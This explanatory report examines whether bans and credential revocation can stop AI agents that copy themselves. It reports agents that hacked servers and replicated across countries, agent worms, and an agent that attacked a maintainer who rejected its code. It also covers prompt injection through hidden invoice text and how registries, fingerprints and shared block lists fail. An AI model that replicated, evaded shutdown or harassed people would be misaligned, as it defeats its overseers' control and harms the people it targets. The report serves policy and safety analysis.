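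Another advantage of correction over sanctions is that nobody has to find the responsible instance. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household whose agents, built on several companies' models, connect to a defence contractor's network without permission. When investigators arrive, some agents have long since shut down, and nobody claims the one that authorised the connection. Investigators would struggle to sanction the right agent, but a developer could still correct the fault if it could establish which model had it.

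### How capable are the models that nobody can withdraw?

If open-weight models were far weaker than closed ones, a fraudster who lost access to a closed model would have to settle for a much less capable agent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directly. The researchers instructed agents to break into a server and install a working copy of a language model on it. The open models copied their own weights, while the closed models, which can't transfer theirs, copied those of Qwen, a family of open models.

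| Model | Type | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | May 2025 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | November 2025 | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | November 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | By May 2026 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | By May 2026 | 33% |

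By early May, an open model running on a single graphics processor had matched GPT-5.4, then about two months old, on this task. Both open models remained far behind Claude Opus 4.6, which was about three months old.

The percentages exclude refusals, which were common. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. The open and closed models also used different software and divided the work differently, so the comparison is rough. Success at this one task doesn't measure the general gap between open and closed models, and the test didn't include newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

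A weaker model may also need less improvement than its test scores suggest. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) argues that small open models had done poorly in earlier hacking tests mainly because they lacked technical information. When the surrounding software supplied that information, a model that runs on one graphics processor could carry out attacks researchers had thought such models couldn't.

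### Can agents copy themselves?

The table shows that some agents can copy a model when told to, under favourable conditions. Air and colleagues gave each server a single, fairly easy weakness and no layers of defence. They measured ability, not whether an agent would copy itself unprompted. For evidence on that, they cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines.

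The copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, researchers gave a single instruction to a Qwen agent running on a machine in Canada. Without further help, it and its successors installed working copies on machines in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

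Copies can still spread when the success rate is low, because each copy may get many attempts. If each copy makes *n* attempts before somebody shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the number of copies tends to grow when *ns* is greater than 1. That takes four attempts per copy at a 33% success rate and 17 at 6%. Shutting copies down quickly therefore helps even when some escape, because it reduces *n*.

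The experiment also shows how banning a closed model could come too late. If an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had already installed a Qwen agent on another machine, suspending the Claude account would stop only the first agent. The Qwen agent would keep following the same instructions, running on weights that Anthropic doesn't control.

Guan and colleagues tested a self-copying agent on a larger, isolated network of 33 machines, which they had set up with common security weaknesses. In 15 runs of seven days each, the agent spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network, and produced up to seven generations of copies. It ran an open-weight model on the machines it had taken over, so no provider could cut it off.

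Withdrawing computing power could still have some effect on such an agent. Copies on small devices ran the model on graphics processors elsewhere in the network, so disconnecting those processors would presumably have stopped these copies, at least until they could reach other processors. The researchers deliberately gave the agent no means of hiding, which should make it easier to detect than a criminal's version.

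Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the earlier evidence in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and were more cautious. They rate autonomous replication as "speculative" because one of the two studies they assessed supported it and the other pointed against it. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and the results for the Claude and GPT models show how much can change in nine months.

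The 2026 experiments provide stronger evidence that agents can copy themselves across poorly defended machines. The review's broader objection still applies, since artificial tests may not predict what happens in real use. Uuk and colleagues warn that researchers may never be able to close this gap between tests and real use responsibly for the most dangerous abilities, because the most realistic test would put other people at risk.

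### What a copy lacks

If a stranger downloads the same model and runs it at home, that copy has the same weights as the original. But the original needed more than its weights to send €18,400 from the firm's account.

| What the invoice agent had | Does the stranger's copy have it? |
|---|---|
| Skill at reading invoices, and susceptibility to hidden text | Yes, both come from the weights |
| The bank credential | No, and the firm has revoked it anyway |
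| The mailbox and supplier database | No, unless somebody copied the contents |
| Notes in memory | Only if somebody copied the files |
| Colleagues who trust its messages | No, unless it can pass for the original |

An agent's standing is especially hard to copy. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, how much business an agent attracts depends on its score and the length of its record, and it loses both when it takes a new name. An established agent may therefore lose more by starting again than by keeping its old name with a damaged score. The re-entry cost of 5 is realistic only if a new account restores everything that made the old one useful.

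This is reassuring for the finance manager. The original agent could pay up to €20,000 without asking anyone, but the stranger's copy would have to persuade someone at the firm to pay. If 2% of requests for €20,000 succeeded, the expected loss per request would be €400. Revocation would therefore have cut the firm's expected loss from one attempt at that amount by 98%.

Revocation would offer much less protection to everybody else. A fraudster who sends the same request to 50 firms can again expect €20,000, because the number of attempts makes up for the lack of a trusted position. Some misuse depends on skill rather than trust, so a copy on a private machine may be just as useful as the original for writing malware or fake invoices.

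A copy can also regain some of the original's access if it obtains a secret that the firm never changed, such as the supplier database's password. An agent doesn't need to run on the same weights to use such a secret, as the key material left over from OpenAI's July incident showed. The finance manager has more to fear from an unrelated agent that finds a working bank credential than from a stranger's copy of the invoice agent that doesn't have one.

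## Can a revocation be made to follow the copies?

If an operator can replace a banned account for a few euros, the sanction has to be tied to something harder to replace. In the invoice agent's case, that could be the building-supplies firm's legal identity, the model's weights, the machine the agent runs on, a sum of money or a record of past work. Each option applies to different copies and burdens honest users differently.

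| Anchor | What a sanction on it stops | Cost to honest users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified person or company | New accounts and agents under the same legal name | Identity checks and less privacy | Forged or borrowed identities; shell companies |
| Model fingerprint (a short code computed from the weights) | Exact copies, where a service can check what is running | Everybody else who uses the model loses it too | A tiny change to the weights gives a new fingerprint |
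| Hardware | Agents whose credential is locked into one machine | Special equipment; a second-hand buyer may inherit a ban | Another machine, or a copy that needs no credential |
| Deposit | Nothing directly, but the operator loses money | Capital they can't use elsewhere | The gain is too large or detection too rare |
| Earned reputation | Access that depends on a good record | A slow start for newcomers | Bought reviews; spare names prepared in advance |

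Banning a model's fingerprint can cover every exact copy, because they all have the same one. This suits a model with a dangerous fault better than a theft directed by a person. If the accounts clerk directed the theft, the ban would shut out the plumbing wholesaler and every other customer of that model, while she could switch to a different one. The ban also works only if the service can tell which weights are running. A bank that receives a payment request from the firm's own machine has to rely on the firm to tell it which model sent the request.

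Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose registering a fingerprint of an agent's model, comparing the agent's later behaviour with it to detect a swapped model, and binding the agent to a human owner and to collateral. They don't rely on the agent's identifier alone because they assume that attackers can copy models and register valid identifiers at negligible cost. Their framework is a formal proposal that no marketplace appears to use.

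### How large would a deposit have to be?

A deposit costs the operator something however cheaply he can return. If he forfeits an amount *D* whenever somebody catches the agent, the earlier condition for deterrence becomes

*g* < *p* × (*D* + min(*V*, *k* + *ℓ*)).

When re-entry is almost free, the last term is close to zero, so *D* must exceed *g*/*p*. The table applies this condition to the invoice agent, assuming that deposited money could otherwise earn 5% a year.

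| Most the agent could take before detection | Chance of forfeiting the deposit | Deposit needed | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 (one payment) | 30% | €66,667 | €3,333 |
| €20,000 | 90% | €22,222 | €1,111 |
| €200,000 (ten payments) | 30% | €666,667 | €33,333 |
| €500 (one payment under a lower limit) | 30% | €1,667 | €83 |

Few small firms could afford the deposit for the old payment limit, but most could afford the deposit for a €500 limit. Deposits therefore work best alongside tight limits and good detection. They can also compensate the victim, which a ban can't do. However, a firm whose agent was hijacked would forfeit its deposit just as a thief would, unless somebody first establishes the cause.

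*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach to register agents in three tiers. The lower tiers would give an agent an identifier and record who is responsible for it. Operators in the highest tier would post a bond.

### Revoking an agent at the root

Blycha and colleagues' own proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), makes the verified person or company the main anchor. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

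1. The firm proves its legal identity to an independent registrar, who opens a record for the agent. The public part of the record shows that an identified person or company stands behind the agent, but not which one.
2. The firm sets out the agent's authority in a contract whose clauses software can check, such as a limit of €20,000 per payment. The agent receives a credential derived from its record.
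3. If the agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent needs its own record and a credential derived from the parent's. The new credential can't permit more than the parent's does.
4. Before each payment, a checkpoint outside the agent compares the payment with the contract. The bank's own checkpoint verifies the credential against the registrar's signed records.
5. After the wrong payment, the finance manager revokes the agent's authority. This invalidates every credential derived from it, and the system notifies the checkpoints of the bank and other companies.

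A copy of the agent then has few ways to resume making payments. An unregistered copy has no credential to show. If it presents a duplicate of the old credential, the bank refuses it once the notice has arrived or the credential has expired. If the firm tries to register the copy as a new agent, the registrar can identify the firm and refuse.

The revocation withdraws authority granted by the firm, so it applies to copies that act for the firm. It doesn't affect the plumbing wholesaler's agent, which has the same weights but gets its authority from somebody else. That is the right result if a dishonest clerk caused the misuse, but if the cause was the model's susceptibility to hidden text, the wholesaler is still exposed to the same attack.

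For the last barrier, Blycha and colleagues propose that the registrar refuse re-registration to a person whose agents have been revoked. But under AULA an agent can also lose its authority because a contract expired or its owner requested it. Taken literally, the rule would bar the building-supplies firm for responsibly shutting down a hijacked agent. A workable rule would have to separate revoking an agent from disqualifying its owner, and would need some form of appeal.

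Cancelling an agent's token at the root may not end the firm's legal liability for what the agent does. Under common law, a principal who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to somebody who deals with it in good faith and hasn't heard that its authority has ended. The firm might owe money on an order the agent placed after the revocation. AULA would let the parties agree in advance that a notice sent through the system counts as notice to each of them. Legislation would have to settle whether it also counts as notice to outsiders.

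### Which parts exist?

Most mechanisms that work today operate inside one organisation. South's paper for the OpenID Foundation finds that OAuth handles agents well where one company controls the accounts and the tools, but may fall short when agents cross company boundaries or work without a user present.

| Part of the chain | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Certificates that identify a running program | Standardised and in use |
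| Delegation from one user to one agent | Standardised in OAuth and in use |
| Tokens that name both the agent and the user it acts for | Proposed as normal practice; agents often still act as the user |
| Proof of authority along a chain of several agents | No deployed standard in an April 2026 survey |
| A public registry that links agents to legal persons | Proposed |
| AULA's format for presenting an agent's legal authority | An outline, with the technical specification still to come |
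| Refusal of unregistered agents by every service | Proposed |

In the April survey, Otsuka and colleagues rated ten standards, regulations and guidelines. They rated only one as ready for production. It covers how to identify running programs, but not what a program is allowed to do.

The Model Context Protocol has relied on open registration, which lets any software sign up with a server and receive credentials. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients. A server that revokes one client's credentials cannot recognise that client if it signs up again.

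Existing registers don't fill the gap. The European Union has legislated for a database in which providers of high-risk AI systems must register themselves and their systems. As Blycha and colleagues point out, an entry doesn't restrict what a system does when it runs, and most agents probably fall outside the high-risk class. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index meant for trillions of agents, with credentials that last less than five minutes and lists of revoked credentials. The index would help a service find an agent and check claims about it. But companies could keep their agents behind their own registries, so the index wouldn't necessarily show who is liable for an agent.

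Nobody has yet shown that AULA reduces harm. Its designers are running simulations that compare it with ordinary controls, but they have not published results. They expect the benefit to depend on the proportion of agents that people register. The company Nooriam developed and maintains AULA's two protocols, so it has an interest in their adoption, although an independent standards body could take them over.

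### A company for the agents

AULA makes an existing person or company answer for an agent. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Humans would own it and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Each legally effective act would need the A-corp's digital certificate, which investigators could trace to its human owners. An AI manager would hold the certificate and could pass limited powers to other agents.

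This lets the law punish the A-corp instead of an individual copy. Suppose fifty copies run a bookkeeping business through one A-corp that owns €200,000 in money and computing credit, and one of them steals €18,400 for the business. Shutting down that copy would barely affect the other 49. If a court makes the A-corp repay the money and fines it €50,000, all fifty lose a quarter of what they had to work with, whichever copy stole the money. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to respond by auditing subordinates and sharing control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly would run out of money and disappear.

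The owner could defeat this by keeping the A-corp almost empty and founding another after a judgment. A minimum deposit would help, as would a registrar who refuses owners with unpaid judgments. Arbel and colleagues would also hold owners responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. But Kolt, as recounted by Blycha and colleagues, points out that under existing agency law a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control he has over it, so an operator may be better off legally if he doesn't control his agent at all. Fixing that weakness would require giving owners a duty to supervise their agents.

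Another objection is that agents are not people, and treating them as owners and wrongdoers confuses the matter. Arbel and colleagues' case for sanctions depends on agents being competent and does not require them to be conscious. But a hijacked invoice agent lacks that competence. A fine would not teach it to recognise hidden text, although it would give the A-corp's managers a reason to pay for better safeguards, and the victim would get the money back.

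The more serious worry is that AI managers who control property would have a reason to protect it from people. Arbel and colleagues discuss the risks of sudden betrayal and gradual loss of human control among the objections to their plan. AULA would instead refuse to register any agent without a clear owner. An A-corp might add some deterrence for a long-running group of agents that humans hardly supervise. For the invoice agent, holding the building-supplies firm liable achieves nearly as much without giving an AI property to protect.

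### When nobody knows the operator

In February 2026 an AI agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. A volunteer maintainer rejected the code, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him. The agent's operator was unknown.

The maintainer could block the agent's account, and the companies hosting the code and the blog could each close one. But he still wouldn't have known whom to ask to stop the agent or whom to sue, and he couldn't have learned whether the operator had ordered the post or hadn't even noticed it. The model's provider, if there was one, could have acted only after linking the public account to a customer account. By contrast, OpenAI was publicly known to have run its agents, so California could sue the company in November 2026, alleging that it developed and tested its models without adequate safeguards.

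The maintainer needed a way to trace the agent to a responsible person, and a sanction that would still apply when that person opened a new account. An identifier for the agent alone would not have provided these. The hosting companies could do so by privately verifying each operator's identity while allowing public pseudonyms. They could then ban an operator without publishing his name, and disclose it if a court ordered them to.

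Even so, the agent could have claimed to be human. To prevent that, the hosts would have to verify everyone who contributes code or writes a blog, including volunteers who have good reasons to stay anonymous. That seems like a lot to require just to prevent abusive posts. Verification would be easier to justify for agents that handle other people's money.

### Shared block lists and checks on cloud customers

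A provider can at best ban a person from its own service. Providers already warn one another about particular actors, but the company that receives a warning still has to investigate and decide whether to act. A shared block list would apply the ban at every participating provider at once.

Suppose a fraudster can use five providers, and each needs 20 days to catch him. If he moves on after each ban, he can operate for 100 days, but only for 20 if the first ban applies to all five. Sharing bans also spreads mistakes. If the providers share 10,000 bans and 1% are wrong, 100 innocent people lose access to all five services instead of one. A fair shared ban list would therefore give reasons, let people appeal and remove old entries. It would work only if the providers could recognise the same person, and they can't when that person uses a stolen key or a reseller's account.

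It's unclear who could run such a list for agents. Blycha and colleagues report that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* finds that nobody has the authority to grant or withdraw agents' identities in an open environment. Reputation records that follow an agent between platforms have the same problem, because they require an agreement that no single platform can bring about.

Cloud companies could enforce a ban against people who run downloaded weights, because those people often rent the companies' machines. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to find out which customers were foreign and keep their names, payment details and internet addresses. In *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, CDT supported the aim of tracking malicious use but objected that parts of the rule conflicted with federal privacy law.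 The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule.

The department did issue a binding rule on access to computing power in November 2026, but it is meant to stop companies based in China and certain other countries from renting large amounts of advanced computing power abroad. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a chip supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide such a company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores roughly 16,000 on this measure, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

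Suppliers have to ask foreign data centres whether any of the centres' customers fall under the restrictions. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says companies may also need to find out about their customers' customers, because the rule covers services that reach a restricted company through intermediaries. The rule took effect on 19 November, and companies have 90 days to obtain a licence for some existing arrangements.

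These checks cover where a customer is based, but not whether anyone has banned him for misuse. A fraudster who runs an agent on a single rented graphics processor is also far below the threshold. Still, data centres that learn who uses their machines could more easily apply a ban later. The rule's legal basis is also open to doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its powers.

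### Where the chain breaks

Even if AULA or something like it existed and the building-supplies firm had registered its agent, revocation at the root would depend on each instance having its own credential. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. With a shared key, revocation can't single out the instance that sent the money. AULA's rule that every copy needs its own record would solve this for copies that the firm's software creates in the approved way. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a sub-agent started outside that software gets no credential. No limits would then apply to it, although services that check for credentials will refuse it.

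A valid credential is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave. Hidden text in a PDF can make the invoice agent pay the fraudster without changing its weights or owner, so every identity check still succeeds. Ramil and colleagues point out that an operator could build a good reputation under a valid identifier and then secretly substitute a malicious model. Their paper and one by Blycha and colleagues both propose watching for departures from an agent's usual behaviour. This may catch a sudden change, but a single payment of €18,400 to a plausible supplier could look normal.

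Some services don't check credentials. In the earlier example, the fraudster who asks 50 firms for money could expect €20,000. If 45 of the firms refuse any request without a valid credential, that falls to €2,000. To make up the difference, he has to find ten times as many firms, which takes an agent little effort. He may not need a credential at all if the request arrives as an ordinary email to a junior colleague. South describes a similar gap for agents that operate a web browser. They click the same buttons as a person, so they bypass the controls companies have built for software.

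According to Blycha and colleagues, some banks have begun to block all other companies' agents from customer accounts because the banks can't tell what the customer authorised. A blanket block doesn't depend on a registry, but it also keeps out agents that customers have legitimately sent.

Downloaded weights have no issuer who could revoke them. In an Anthropic experiment from October 2026 that Blycha and colleagues cite, an openly available model spread to all eight machines of a test network in four of five trials, though the researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into. A registry could not have stopped it, because the copies could spread without anyone's permission. A registry can make it harder for such copies to buy computing power or sell their work, to the extent that the businesses they approach check credentials. Copies on hijacked machines can run without doing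 either. A credential locked into a chip would not help much here, since the intruder could still use the machine's processor to run the model.

As more services check who is behind an agent, people who can't or won't identify themselves will be able to use agents in fewer places. Anyone without accepted documents could not run an agent that deals with a bank or a shop, and a hobbyist would face the same paperwork as a company. Admitting newcomers without proof of identity would again let operators return under new names after a revocation, so newcomers would have to accept low limits or a waiting period. AULA keeps names out of its public records to protect privacy, but the registrar still holds them and discloses them as local law provides. An operator's anonymity would therefore depend on the registrar's security and on which government can demand the list.
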